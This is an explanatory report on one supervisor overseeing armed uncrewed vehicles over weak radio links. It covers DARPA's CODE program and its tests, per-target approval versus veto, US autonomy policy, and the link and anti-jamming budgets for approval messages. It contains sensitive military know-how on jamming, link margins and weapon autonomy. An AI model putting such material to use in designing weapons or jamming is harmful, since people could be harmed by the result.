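# Bandwidth-limited supervision of armed uncrewed vehicles

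## Why let a vehicle act alone but make it ask before it fires?

In bandwidth-limited supervision, one person supervises a group of armed uncrewed vehicles (aircraft, boats or ground vehicles with nobody aboard) over a radio connection that is weak or keeps dropping out. The vehicles navigate, search and divide up the work by themselves. The supervisor sets their tasks and answers their requests but doesn't steer them. When the vehicles find something to attack, they hold fire until they receive a short approval from the supervisor. They have more autonomy than a remotely piloted drone, which a crew flies from a distance, but less than an autonomous weapon, which picks and attacks targets without further human input once activated. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency for high-risk projects, developed software for this kind of operation in a program called CODE (Collaborative Operations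 in Denied Environment).

### What remote piloting needs from a radio link

According to *CODE*, DARPA's summary of its program of that name, most uncrewed aircraft of the time needed continuous control by a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, supported by numerous analysts. The pilot flies the aircraft remotely and the sensor operator points the camera. Both work from live video, so the aircraft must send video and receive commands throughout the flight. This traffic travels over a radio connection called the link, either directly or through relays such as satellites.

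*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015), an essay on how people might control large groups of robots, describes connectivity in terms of bandwidth, latency and reliability. Bandwidth is the number of bits the link carries per second. Live video uses most of it, since one usable compressed stream takes roughly a million bits per second or more and each aircraft needs its own stream. Latency is delay. If a pilot in Nevada flies an aircraft on the other side of the world through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometers up, each command travels at least 72,000 kilometers, which takes light a quarter of a second. The picture showing the result takes another quarter of a second to come back. Pilots can tolerate that delay in level flight. Reliability is harder to compromise on, because a pilot who loses the picture can no longer fly the aircraft.

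Distance weakens the link even when nobody interferes with it. Doubling the range cuts the received power to a quarter, and a weaker signal carries fewer bits per second. Terrain such as a ridge can block the link altogether, because the radio waves that carry video travel in nearly straight lines. The curve of the Earth can block it too. Even over flat ground, an aircraft 300 meters up drops below the radio horizon of a ground antenna at about 70 kilometers. A relay overhead can get the signal past both obstacles, but it adds another radio hop that can fail.

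An enemy can also jam the receiver by transmitting noise or signals that keep it from making out the intended message. Other things being equal, a jammer ten times closer to the receiver than the friendly transmitter needs only a hundredth of the power for its signal to arrive just as strong. An aircraft deep in hostile territory is usually closer to the enemy's transmitters than to its own side's.

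The American drone campaigns of the 2000s and 2010s mostly escaped these problems. In a 2018 article for the defense news site C4ISRNET, the journalist Kelsey Atherton called remotely piloted vehicles "an anomaly of open skies", possible only where no hostile aircraft fly and nobody interferes with radio signals. Those conditions already did not hold in Syria. Alexander Kott, then chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, told Atherton that the hard part on a future battlefield would be sending sensor data back, because of congestion and enemy interference. CODE's developers had to plan for no more than 50 kilobits per second to the human commander, a twentieth of what a one-megabit-per-second video stream needs.

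### Six aircraft and one missile launcher

Suppose six armed aircraft are searching hilly country for a truck that fires missiles. Its crew keeps it under cover, drives it out to fire, and leaves within minutes. Nobody knows where it is when the aircraft take off.

Under remote control, six pilots and six sensor operators run the search, supported by analysts. People make every decision, including which valley to look into, whether the shape under the netting is the launcher or a timber truck, whether to attack, and when to release the weapon. Six video streams and six sets of commands must cross the link without a break. When a ridge or a jammer cuts off one aircraft, its crew can no longer use it to search or attack. In 2019 CODE's program manager said that an aircraft without the new software then went back to its last programmed mission, as reported in Air Recognition's *DARPA presents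 more details on unmanned aircraft equipped with CODE*.

One supervisor can be in charge while the aircraft do the searching. The supervisor marks out the area and says what to look for. The aircraft split the area between them, choose their own routes and close the gap if one of them is lost. For an hour the link may carry nothing but brief status reports. When the software on one aircraft classifies an object as the launcher, the aircraft sends a request with the object's position, the classification and perhaps a small still image. The supervisor answers yes or no to this attack (per-target approval), and the aircraft must hold fire until the answer arrives (deferral). After a yes, the weapon can steer itself over the last stretch to the selected target without a link (terminal guidance).

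Deferral greatly reduces the traffic. A supervisor doesn't need the continuous link that a pilot does, but the link has to work during the few minutes when the launcher is in the open, and the launcher's crew chooses those minutes. The person who gives the approval need not be the one who set the tasks. Scharre suggests that if a swarm is too much for one controller, one person could monitor the health of the vehicles, another could set goals, and another could approve high-risk actions such as the use of force.

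When an aircraft is fully autonomous after launch, people make all their decisions before takeoff. A commander decides whether to send it and chooses the area, the hours and the type of target. After that, the aircraft doesn't need to send or receive anything, and if it finds a launcher, it attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, explains that such weapons appeal to militaries because they could operate where communications are degraded or denied and other systems might not.

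If a vehicle fires without asking, nobody judges the particular target or what is next to it. Defenders of autonomous weapons have two replies. One is that human judgment over force is broader than a decision about each target, and covers how, when, where and why somebody uses the weapon. The Congressional Research Service reads US policy that way. The US government made the other in a 2018 paper, arguing that automated identification and engagement can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Both replies have some force, but neither gives a person the chance to notice, before the vehicle fires, that the supposed launcher is a timber truck.

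### In the loop, on the loop, and the meaning of silence

Public debate about these weapons usually uses the phrase "human in the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes the loop as a general stand-in for a decision-making process, and quotes a congressman who wants "a very strong human in the loop" for AI. A person in the loop must approve an attack before it happens. A person on the loop watches and may veto it. A person out of the loop does neither once the weapon is active.

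*Principles into Practice*, a work on military AI ethics, concludes that the phrase "in the loop" is deeply ambiguous unless one says which loop. Its example is the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that guides itself to its target. The pilot is in the loop when deciding to launch the missile, but nobody is in the loop during its flight. For the six aircraft, the loop that matters is the decision to attack a particular target.

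When the link works well, the two arrangements look almost the same. In both, the supervisor sees the same request with the same picture and can prevent the attack. Only the programmed rule differs. With the supervisor in the loop, the aircraft attacks only if it receives approval, while with the supervisor on the loop, it attacks unless it receives a refusal within, say, thirty seconds.

Requiring approval and allowing only a veto lead to different outcomes when the link is jammed. If the aircraft sends a request and receives no reply, the supervisor may have refused, be busy with another aircraft, never have received the request, or have sent an answer that was lost in the noise. These cases are identical at the aircraft's receiver. If approval is required, the aircraft does not attack, and the launcher drives off, possibly to fire later. If the supervisor has only a veto, the attack goes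 ahead even while the supervisor is trying to stop it.

Suppose each message has a 70 percent chance of getting through in time, independently of the others. A request and its answer then both arrive 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). With the supervisor in the loop, about half of the attacks the supervisor would have approved never happen. With the supervisor on the loop, all of those attacks happen, but so do about half of the attacks the supervisor would have stopped. Jamming therefore protects the enemy's launcher when the supervisor is in the loop, but it removes the only safeguard for the timber truck when the supervisor is on the loop.

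US policy draws its main line in the same place. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, classifies a weapon whose operator can only intervene and halt it as a kind of autonomous weapon, because it can select and engage targets with no further input. A weapon that must ask an operator before firing is semi-autonomous. It may find, track and identify potential targets, rank selected ones, decide when to fire and home in, provided that an operator selects the individual target or "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. By that standard, choosing "the launcher at this crossroads" counts as human selection, but choosing "any launcher of this model" does not.

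The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* required that, if communications degraded or failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The 2023 version drops that sentence, but its definitions have a similar effect. Aircraft that started choosing targets when the link failed would have an autonomous mode, and an offensive weapon with such a mode needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

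That is a review, not a ban, and the same was true in 2012. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and commentators keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that US policy does not contain. The definitions may soon change. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

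Critics of autonomous weapons have long distrusted the supervisor's veto. In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. The same is clearly true of a supervisor whose veto cannot get through a jammed link.

### What deferral offers, and where it is exposed

Deferral appeals to budget officers because it promises fewer people per vehicle. CODE's program manager said that existing procedures required at least one operator for each aircraft, and that the new software would let one operator command several. DARPA's stated ambition went further, to a single mission commander directing every uncrewed vehicle a mission needs. Sandia National Laboratories' *One-Control Many*, a project with a similar aim, puts the number at three to six ground and air vehicles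 per operator. In the launcher hunt, deferral reduces the number of operators from twelve to one.

The other promise is that a person still makes the lethal decisions. Under deferral, the machines do work in which most mistakes do little harm (a badly chosen search route wastes fuel), and a human decides whether to fire, where a mistake can kill someone. The two promises conflict somewhat, because the person who remains after the staffing cuts must judge every request, and two aircraft may find something in the same minute.

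A more serious problem is that the approval travels over the same link whose weakness was the reason for making the aircraft autonomous. If the link were strong and steady, crews could fly the aircraft remotely, and staffing would be the only argument for deferral. If the link is dead, no approval arrives and the aircraft can search but not strike. Deferral is useful when the link is too poor for video but good enough for a short exchange at the right moment.

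Scharre writes that the best swarm would use bandwidth when it has it and fall back on decentralized decisions when it does not. That is sound advice for searching. Six aircraft that lose contact with their base can keep dividing up the valleys, and CODE has done something similar with real aircraft. DARPA (2019) describes six aircraft over the Arizona desert that carried out their mission objectives even with communications offline. Human approval has no such fallback, because a decision made on board is no longer a human's.

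Designers can answer that approval takes very few bits to send and that slow messages are much harder to jam than fast ones, though how much this helps depends on the jammer. If an aircraft is aiming at a launcher that is about to fire missiles and no answer is getting through, its commander will have an obvious reason to want silence to mean yes. Making that change could take little engineering, because the aircraft already does everything except decide whether to fire. The 2023 directive expressly covers weapons that have both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes.

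## What did DARPA's CODE program build, and what did its tests show?

CODE produced software that DARPA wanted to install on aircraft the armed forces already owned. The agency invited bids on April 25, 2014. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014), it wanted work in four areas. The first was autonomy for individual vehicles, which had to manage their own equipment and flight paths in routine and abnormal conditions. The second was autonomy for the team, which needed a shared picture of its surroundings before it could plan together. The third was an interface through which a commander could follow several vehicles at once, change their objectives and step in when necessary. The last was an open architecture, meaning common standards that let one company's software run alongside another's.

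DARPA planned three phases. The first, for analysis and design, had $14.3 million for contractors. The second had $15 million for detailed design and early flights, and the third had $25 million for three series of flight tests, to end in 2018. These sums total $54.3 million, but the yearly figures for the whole program total about $131 million for fiscal years 2014 to 2019, though the amounts for 2015 and 2019 are plans. The yearly figures come from DARPA's budget document *Advanced Aerospace Systems* (2015) and its 2017, 2018 and 2019 editions. DARPA presumably spent the difference on aircraft, test ranges, government engineers and additions to the contracts.

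DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) describes the aim of having one person command six or more vehicles at once. Jean-Charles Ledé, then the program manager, compared the vehicles to wolves that hunt in packs "with minimal communication".

DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), a notice to industry, counts cruise missiles and decoys as "unmanned aircraft," so some of these vehicles would not come back. If a supervisor's approval never arrives, a drone can fly its bombs home, but a cruise missile is itself the weapon and can circle only until its fuel runs out. The notice also lists ways for vehicles to help each other. One with a long-range sensor could locate a target and guide a less capable one toward it. Several could look at the same object from different angles, relay messages, or help a vehicle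 that had lost its own navigation.

In 2016 DARPA awarded the second phase of CODE to two teams, led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. Lockheed Martin received $7.4 million, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Six other companies and institutes from the first phase, including SRI International and Soar Technology, supported the two teams. According to DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016), the first phase had shown the value of teamwork in simulation, and the teams had picked about 20 behaviors to develop. The capabilities listed in DARPA's 2017 budget document include reaching a moving target from several directions at the same time, reassigning targets after the team loses an aircraft, and using "terse" message formats to share data and divide up tasks. By January 2018 DARPA had chosen Raytheon to finish the software.

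### What the supervisor sees and approves

A video of the interface, which appeared online in May 2016, gives the most detailed view of how approval could work. As Scharre describes it in *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, one operator has four groups, named Aces, Badger, Cobra and Disco, each with two to four aircraft. The operator gives a group a general order, such as to orbit at a place or follow a route, and its aircraft work out the details among themselves.

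The operator then orders Disco Group to find and destroy all antiaircraft artillery in an area, and draws a box on the map with the cursor. The aircraft fly into the box and search it. When they find something, they send the operator a suggested classification, and the operator clicks to confirm that one object is a Scud (a ballistic missile) and another is antiaircraft artillery. The aircraft still have no permission to fire. A few seconds later, a tone signals that Disco Group has drawn up a plan to strike an SA-12, a surface-to-air missile system. The plan includes a photograph and a confidence figure of 90 percent. When the operator opens it, a small diagram shows the expected damage area around the target, with a hospital just outside it. The operator clicks "Yes" to approve the strike.

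Confirming a classification and reviewing the strike plan should be separate decisions because a correctly identified object can still be a bad target, depending on what is next to it. The operator confirms the classification to make sure that a supposed launcher isn't really a timber truck, and reviews the strike plan to consider what would happen to a nearby hospital. In its 2015 description, DARPA also let the supervisor tell the team to collect more data instead of answering yes or no. That would be the natural reply from a supervisor who doubted a figure of 90 percent.

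The same scene shows why a search order is a poor substitute for approving each attack. The operator asked the aircraft to find antiaircraft artillery. The aircraft also reported a ballistic missile, and the strike plan was for a missile system, which strictly speaking is not artillery. The video may use "artillery" loosely. But if the aircraft had taken the search order as permission to fire on any target they proposed, they would have hit something the operator had not named.

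A month later, in June 2016, DARPA's description of the interface made approval look more like a setting. In its example, the commander circles some aircraft on the screen, calls them Group 1, circles part of the map and tells Group 1 to search there. The software forms the group, splits the search among its members and gives their earlier tasks to the remaining aircraft. It displays the new plan, including any effect on other objectives. It then either carries out the plan directly or waits for the commander's approval, "depending on pre-set mission rules".

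That example describes a search plan, and DARPA did not say that the same setting governed attacks. Still, the designers evidently wanted software that could either wait or proceed, depending on a choice made before the mission. If such a setting also governed attacks, a military user could switch deferral in CODE on or off.

### A pop-up target and no second request

In another CODE video that Scharre describes, two teams of vehicles, A and B, set out to destroy a surface-to-air missile system that a person selected before launch. They share navigation and sensor data and steer around threats on the way. When a "critical pop-up target" appears, meaning an important target that was not part of the plan, Team A turns to attack it without requesting permission from the human commander supervising the mission. Team B continues toward the original target.

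Scharre concludes that the person is in the loop for the first target and on the loop for the second. The commander is like a football coach who can call a time-out but otherwise watches the team adapt. The film is meant to explain a concept and may omit an approval step for brevity. However, Scharre calls the vehicles missiles at this point, and a missile has little time to wait for approval.

DARPA's written summary of the program has the same gap. In one sentence, the vehicles recommend team actions to a supervisor "who would approve or disapprove" them. In the next, they find targets and engage them "as appropriate under established rules of engagement", which are a force's standing orders about when and against whom it may use weapons. Scharre relies on the second sentence, which does not mention a person, to argue that DARPA appeared to leave open the possibility of autonomous weapons.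 The first sentence, which Scharre does not discuss, weakens that argument but doesn't refute it, because DARPA did not say whether every attack counts as a team action or what the vehicles should do with a recommendation that cannot reach the supervisor.

The technical specification for developers does not resolve this either. It capped the data rate to the commander and called for a "concise but comprehensive targeting chipset" so that the commander could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" or evaluate other options. In targeting jargon, a chip is a small image cut out of a larger one. DARPA borrowed the phrase about human judgment from the Pentagon's directive, and Scharre points out that it could cover autonomous weapons.

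The images are better evidence of DARPA's intentions than the borrowed phrase. Aircraft that always chose their own targets would have much less reason to send pictures of them over such a narrow link, so developers had to make it possible for a person to judge a target. But the wording Scharre quotes did not require the aircraft to wait for that judgment.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who opposes autonomous weapons, told Scharre that projects such as CODE suggested the United States expected to be able to deploy such weapons one day. Scharre adds that target-recognition software had historically been too unreliable to trust without a person, but that CODE's aircraft could partly compensate by viewing an object from several sides and with different kinds of sensor. He argues that if this worked well enough, the Pentagon would have to decide whether to authorize autonomous weapons.

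Better recognition would also mean fewer mistaken requests for a supervisor to review. How far it could replace the supervisor depends partly on what causes the mistakes. Extra viewing angles help when a tree hides half of the truck from one camera. They help less against a good decoy, which looks like a launcher from every side, and they don't help decide whether a strike so close to a hospital is worth the risk.

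### What flew and what was simulated

DARPA used the RQ-23 Tigershark, a small uncrewed aircraft, for its flight tests. The teams modified it so that CODE's software could control its direction, altitude, speed and sensors, according to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018). The second-phase flights took place at the Naval Air Weapons Station China Lake in California, mainly to validate the software architecture and the equipment for testing it. Ledé said that the flights exceeded that objective and showed "promising progress" toward the teamwork the program aimed to develop.

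GovConWire's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) Phase 2 Flight Tests*, which accompanies a video of the flights, reports that the Lockheed Martin and Raytheon teams' aircraft navigated without GPS, changed formation, and found and engaged ground targets with minimal supervision. They also adapted when the group lost an aircraft or met an unexpected threat.

The later tests, at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, used more aircraft under harder conditions. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) covers a three-week series of tests. DARPA held the final demonstration in February 2019 and described it the following month.

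| Tests | Live aircraft | Virtual aircraft | Extent | Reported loss of signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Lake, second phase | 2 | 4 | Numerous flights by two teams | GPS |
| Yuma, 2018 | Up to 6 | Up to 24 | Three weeks of ground and flight tests | GPS and communications, for extended periods |
| Yuma, February 2019 | 6 | Up to 14 | Four runs | GPS and communications |

The Tigersharks were real aircraft, and CODE's software had to coordinate them in real time. The other aircraft and the enemy were simulated. In 2018 a simulated network of air defenses protected the targets, and in 2019 the mission team activated virtual targets, threats and countermeasures during the runs. The White Force Network, a system from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, supplied these effects. With it, DARPA could test the aircraft against missile batteries without building them, and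 the team could change the situation during flight. DARPA's plan for the final demonstration called for limited advance knowledge of the opposing side's positions and tactics, so that the software could not simply follow a script.

A virtual target is a weak test of recognition. If the simulation gives an aircraft's software a launcher's location, the test can show whether the software plans and divides up the attack sensibly. But the software does not have to spot the launcher under camouflage netting or tell it apart from a truck. DARPA could therefore learn a lot about teamwork from the February 2019 runs, but much less about how often the aircraft would propose the wrong target.

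DARPA did not report how it cut off communications. Engineers might have jammed a real radio, switched it off, or used software to discard messages. A test link probably kept working while the mission link was down, because the aircraft had to receive the virtual threats somehow, unless engineers loaded them all before takeoff. Keeping a test link is a sensible way to run a trial safely, and the trial would still show what the aircraft do without instructions, but not how hard it is to get a short approval message through jamming.

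The tests also differed from combat in speed. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for, and the testers scaled the virtual threats to match. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometers per hour covers 20 kilometers in a minute and a half. At 80 kilometers per hour it would take fifteen minutes, unless the testers also cut the distance to two kilometers. Software can handle either timescale, but a supervisor can study a photograph far more carefully in fifteen minutes than in ninety seconds. DARPA did not publish the scaling, so outsiders cannot tell how much time the commander had.

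### Did anyone approve the attacks when communications failed?

In DARPA's account of the 2018 tests, a mission commander supervised the aircraft at first. When communications became poor or failed, the aircraft kept to the intent of the mission plan and pursued its objectives "without live human direction". DARPA also wrote that the aircraft searched for, located and engaged pre-planned and pop-up targets in scenarios without communications or GPS.

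On the plain reading, nobody approved the attacks on pop-up targets one by one. No one could have approved such a target before takeoff, because it was not yet known, or after the aircraft found it, if no message could get through. In that case the mission plan must have served as advance authorization, which is permission to attack a class of targets within a set place and time, given before the vehicle finds any. The aircraft would then have behaved as autonomous weapons, though against a simulated enemy.

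The account still doesn't rule out that the aircraft waited for human approval. Scott Wierzbanowski, who had taken over from Ledé as program manager, said that communications were out "for extended periods", which need not mean the whole time. An aircraft could have found a target during an outage and sent its request once the link came back. "Engage" is also ambiguous. Engaging a simulated target only produces a result in a computer, and the testers may have assumed an approval that a real mission would require.

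DARPA listed the program's results for fiscal year 2018, which ended that September, in its budget documents. They include a single commander planning and carrying out missions and "providing authorization to engage simulated targets", so human authorization was part of the reported results as well as the 2016 video. A separate entry reports collaborative strike, jamming and search, "paired with GPS- and communications-denied mission execution". DARPA did not say that the results in these two entries were achieved together, or that a commander authorized an attack over a failing link.

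The wording also changed between the plan and the result. A year earlier, DARPA had planned for the commander to run "an end-to-end mission scenario" that included authorization. The list of results mentions only "mission scenarios", and a complex end-to-end scenario under one commander appears among the plans for 2019. The change may just be editing, or it may mean that by September 2018 the commander had authorized attacks only in shorter exercises, not as part of a complete mission. DARPA's description of the final demonstration reports success in carrying out mission objectives but does not mention authorization.

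DARPA's announcements of the Yuma tests omit details that ordinary test records would include: which mission rules were in force on each run, how many requests the aircraft sent, how many the commander approved or refused, how long each answer took, and how many identifications were mistaken. The agency planned an independent modeling and simulation study to validate the final software in 2019, but its March 2019 announcement of the last flights includes no results from one.

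None of DARPA's accounts of the flights describes an aircraft that found a target, could not reach its supervisor, and held fire. Such a case would be the most telling result about deferral, and it may have happened without being reported. But DARPA measured success by how well the aircraft pursued their objectives after losing contact, so an aircraft that held fire would have counted as leaving part of its mission undone. The tests are therefore decent evidence that a team of aircraft can keep working without a link, but almost no evidence that it will hold fire until it can reach its supervisor.

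### Tousley's answer

Scharre asked Bradford Tousley, the director of DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, which ran CODE, about human approval. Tousley said, "That final decision is with humans, period," but that decision could be about the mission as a whole. People would set the goals and oversee the fighting because they were still better than machines at noticing anomalies and reacting to the unexpected. Whether they would also authorize every target was "a rule of engagement-dependent decision". Tousley said that in a very intense war against an equal opponent, the rules might be more relaxed, and commanders would rely on the autonomy that engineers had already built in.

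Scharre objected that even a person who only monitors the vehicles needs some connection to them. Tousley was not worried, because he thought an enemy could not jam everywhere all the time. He said a link between two missiles flying perhaps 300 meters apart would be harder to jam than a link over 1,000 miles. He still wanted "some low data rate" to keep a person involved.

Tousley is right that short links are harder to break. A link between two missiles lets them coordinate, but it can carry a human's approval only if a chain of such links reaches a human. DARPA's illustrations of CODE included such a chain, with relay drones connecting the team to a crewed aircraft farther from the fighting. The vehicles may then need only a modest link to reach their supervisor, but every relay has to survive.

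Scharre came to think Tousley was not being evasive. Tousley saw CODE as the next step in decades of growing automation in weapons. DARPA's job was to "take that technical question off the table" by showing what was possible, while military commanders and policymakers decided how to use it. Tousley accepted that a swarm able to carry out a mission could also carry it out against the wrong target, and he wanted as many fail-safes as possible. His greatest worry was that autonomy would advance far beyond anyone's ability to test it, and he said commanders would never deploy a system they did not trust.

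This division of labor is reasonable for a research agency, and it explains the ambiguous documents better than a hidden plan to build autonomous weapons would. It also means that CODE's engineering does not guarantee per-target approval. If the requirement comes from the rules of engagement, commanders can relax it without rebuilding the aircraft. According to Tousley, they would be most likely to do so in a war against an equal opponent, which is also where jamming is likely to be heaviest.

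### What became of the software

DARPA's part in CODE ended in 2019, and Naval Air Systems Command, which develops and buys the US Navy's aircraft, took ownership of the software. C4ISRNET described the software as government-owned code that the Navy and Air Force could adapt to their existing aircraft. The Navy had already set up a repository and a laboratory for it. Stephen Kracinovich, who directed autonomy strategy at the command's aircraft division, told DARPA that the Navy would offer the software and a secure development environment to the rest of the Pentagon.

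Ledé, who had moved to the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that CODE used "play-based tactics", so users could create new tactics fairly easily from one mission to the next. Wierzbanowski expected the services to build on DARPA's work and "add on what they need". The services would then also write any rule about waiting for approval.

GA-ASI (2020), the maker of the Predator drone, reported that on October 28, 2020 a government-supplied copy of CODE steered an Avenger, a much larger jet-powered drone, for more than two hours without traditional pilot input. The company had added functions for a team of up to six aircraft to search the sky for other aircraft, and on this flight five of the six were virtual. The operator set the objectives on a small commercial computer, and the software coordinated the search. GA-ASI did not report any request to fire.

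Seapower reported on another Avenger flight in which engineers used CODE to connect an AI agent to an infrared sensor that can detect distant threats without revealing its position. The agent had learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The companies involved presented the work as a step toward collaborative combat aircraft, the uncrewed jets the US military wants to fly alongside its crewed fighters.

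## How much link does an approval need, and how well does it resist jamming?

Scharre told Atherton that CODE's planning limit of 50 kilobits per second was like a 1990s dial-up modem, and guessed that it could carry a snapshot every two seconds. At that rate, each snapshot could be no larger than 100 kilobits, or 12.5 kilobytes.

### What fits into 50 kilobits per second

Over a link of 50 kilobits per second, a 10-kilobyte picture takes 1.6 seconds to send, and a 20-kilobyte picture takes 3.2 seconds. If six vehicles share the link equally, each gets about 8.3 kilobits per second and takes about 19 seconds to send a 20-kilobyte picture. If they take turns using the full link instead, the first picture arrives after 3.2 seconds and the last after about 19, so the average wait falls to about 11 seconds. These are best cases, because a real link uses some of its capacity for addresses, error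 correction and repeated transmissions.

An approval might be 200 bits long, with 80 bits to identify the vehicle, the request, the time and the answer, and 120 bits for a code that proves who sent it. It would cross the link in 4 milliseconds. Sending 800 of these approvals would take as long as sending one 20-kilobyte picture.

A 50-kilobit-per-second link cannot carry live video from six aircraft. At one megabit per second each, the streams would need 120 times that capacity. Some users want much better video. For civilian rescue drones, *UAV Control and Communication Enabled Low-Altitude Economy* (2026) lists a requirement of at least 25 megabits per second from the drone, but only 300 kilobits per second toward it.

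A single radar image can also be too big for the link. Ghashghai (2004), in *Communications Networks to Support Integrated Intelligence, Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Strike Operations*, a RAND study of data links for combat aircraft, considered images of about 37 million pixels with a resolution of one foot. At eight bits per pixel and without compression, one such image would occupy CODE's link for 99 minutes. A 20,000-pixel piece, covering a square about 43 meters across, would take 3.2 seconds. Ghashghai notes that software can reduce traffic by picking out a few small areas to send, though the saving depends on how many false alarms it raises. CODE's targeting images use the same approach. The drawback is that software chooses which 43-meter square the supervisor sees, and a hospital 50 meters from the launcher would be outside the picture.

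### Summaries first, pictures on request

A vehicle can also save capacity by sending a description before any picture. Xu (2026), in *Semantics First, Pixels Later*, built software for a surveillance drone that looks for events its operator has specified, such as several people converging on one spot. The drone first sends a record of each event, averaging 25 bytes (200 bits), the same size as the approval above. It then sends positions and pictures if the link has room. The software cuts large packets into 256-byte pieces so that a new alert never waits behind a whole picture. At 50 kilobits per second, this would cut the longest wait from 3.2 seconds to about 41 milliseconds. When the drone cannot decide whether an event happened, it sends a record marking it as uncertain, so the operator does not mistake silence for an all-clear.

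The records got through very poor links. When Xu slowed an emulated link from one megabit per second to 300 bits per second, the accuracy of a language model answering questions from the records fell only from 74 to 72 percent. But on footage kept back for the final test, the records that the drone's software produced from video helped the language model no more than receiving nothing. Records built from annotated footage did much better, so the problem was recognition, which a faster link would not have improved. A supervisor who receives only "launcher, 90 percent" needs the picture to have a chance of catching a classifier's mistake.

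DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition, is a well-documented case of one person supervising a group of robots in this way, though it involved no weapons or jammers. Teams sent robots into mines, tunnels and caves to find objects such as backpacks and fire extinguishers. Only one member of each team, the "Human Supervisor", could communicate with the robots during a run. Team CERBERUS, which used walking and flying robots, finished sixth in the first event in 2019 and won the final in 2021.

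In the first event, each CERBERUS ground robot could stream whatever data the supervisor had requested, and the supervisor had to work with several computers. For the second event, the team had robots send a single laser scan or terrain map when the supervisor asked for one, because this data took up a lot of capacity and the supervisor rarely needed it (Tranzatto, Mascarich and colleagues, 2022, *CERBERUS*). For the final, the team also divided all data into essential and non-essential (*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, 2022). Every robot could always send its status, map and reports of objects, but only the robot that the supervisor had selected could send camera streams.

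When a robot recognized an object, it combined several sightings into one report and sent it. The supervisor heard a sound and saw the camera image with a box around the object, then accepted the report, rejected it or corrected the type of object. If the robot was out of range, it stored the report and sent it after reconnecting.

This exchange is close to what deferral needs, but the conditions were much easier. Near their first relay, the robots had about 200 megabits per second, 4,000 times CODE's limit. A backpack in a mine also stays where it is, so a stored report remains useful, whereas a missile launcher may be gone by the time the vehicle reconnects. When the supervisor wrongly accepted a report, the only consequence was that the team sent the judges a wrong answer.

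### Why a slow message is hard to jam

A short message can cross a weak link quickly. It can also cross a jammed link if the sender slows it down.

Engineers measure jamming at a receiver by the jamming-to-signal ratio, the power arriving from the jammer divided by the power arriving from the friendly transmitter. They usually give it in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB means ten times as much, 20 dB a hundred times and 30 dB a thousand times. Warrington (2022) explains in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* that a positive figure means the jammer is stronger at the receiver's antenna, and a negative one usually means the jamming is not effective.

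A receiver can pick out a signal much weaker than the jamming if the transmitter has spread that signal over a wide band of frequencies. *EP for Communications*, a US Air Force Academy course reading, describes the method. The transmitter multiplies each bit by a fast, random-looking pattern of pluses and minuses, called chips, which the receiver also knows. The receiver multiplies what arrives by the same pattern and adds up the results. The friendly chips now all have the same sign, so they reinforce one another. The jammer's noise does not match the pattern, so its pluses and minuses largely cancel.

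With 1,000 chips per bit, the friendly signal's amplitude adds up to 1,000 times that of one chip, and its power to a million times. The power of the noise grows only a thousandfold. The signal has therefore gained a factor of 1,000 on the jammer, or 30 dB, although the jammer is transmitting as strongly as before. This advantage is the processing gain:

Gp = 10 log10(W / R)

Here W is the width of the spread band in hertz and R is the data rate in bits per second. Each tenfold cut in the data rate adds 10 dB.

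In this example, the band is 50 megahertz wide and the jammer's signal arrives 20 dB stronger than the friendly one. The receiver also needs the friendly signal to exceed the remaining noise by some margin. Ghashghai's calculations use a margin of 12 dB in one place and 10 dB in another, and the table uses 12 dB.

| Traffic | Data rate | Processing gain | Left after the jammer | Left after the receiver's needs |
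|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 5 Mbit/s | 10 dB | −10 dB | −22 dB |
| All of CODE's planned link | 50 kbit/s | 30 dB | 10 dB | −2 dB |
| Slow approval | 200 bit/s | 54 dB | 34 dB | 22 dB |

Video fails, and the 50-kilobit link is borderline. USAFA works through the same figures, 30 dB of gain against a jammer 20 dB above the signal, and concludes that the link works. It falls 2 dB short by Ghashghai's stricter allowance, though good error correction could make up the difference. The slow approval gets through with 22 dB to spare, but its 200 bits take a second to send at 200 bits per second, instead of 4 milliseconds on the 50-kilobit link. That delay matters little when a launcher is in the open for a few minutes.

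Engineers have long designed military links to trade data rate for jam resistance. *A Data Link Design with a Variable Data Rate* (Campbell, Palo and Poole, 1980), from MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the US government, describes a link for uncrewed vehicles on attack and reconnaissance missions. The design assigned less than one kilobit per second to control messages and up to 575 kilobits per second to video, and the paper notes that the link toward the vehicle generally did not need to carry video. A later family of US military links could drop from about 270 to 10 megabits per second under jamming. Ghashghai credits this 27-fold cut with about 14 dB of extra margin, which matches the formula. Civilian radios make the same trade. *Communication Channel Modelling of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2026) attributes the longer range of LoRa, a slow radio standard, over Wi-Fi to its lower data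 rate and stronger spreading gain.

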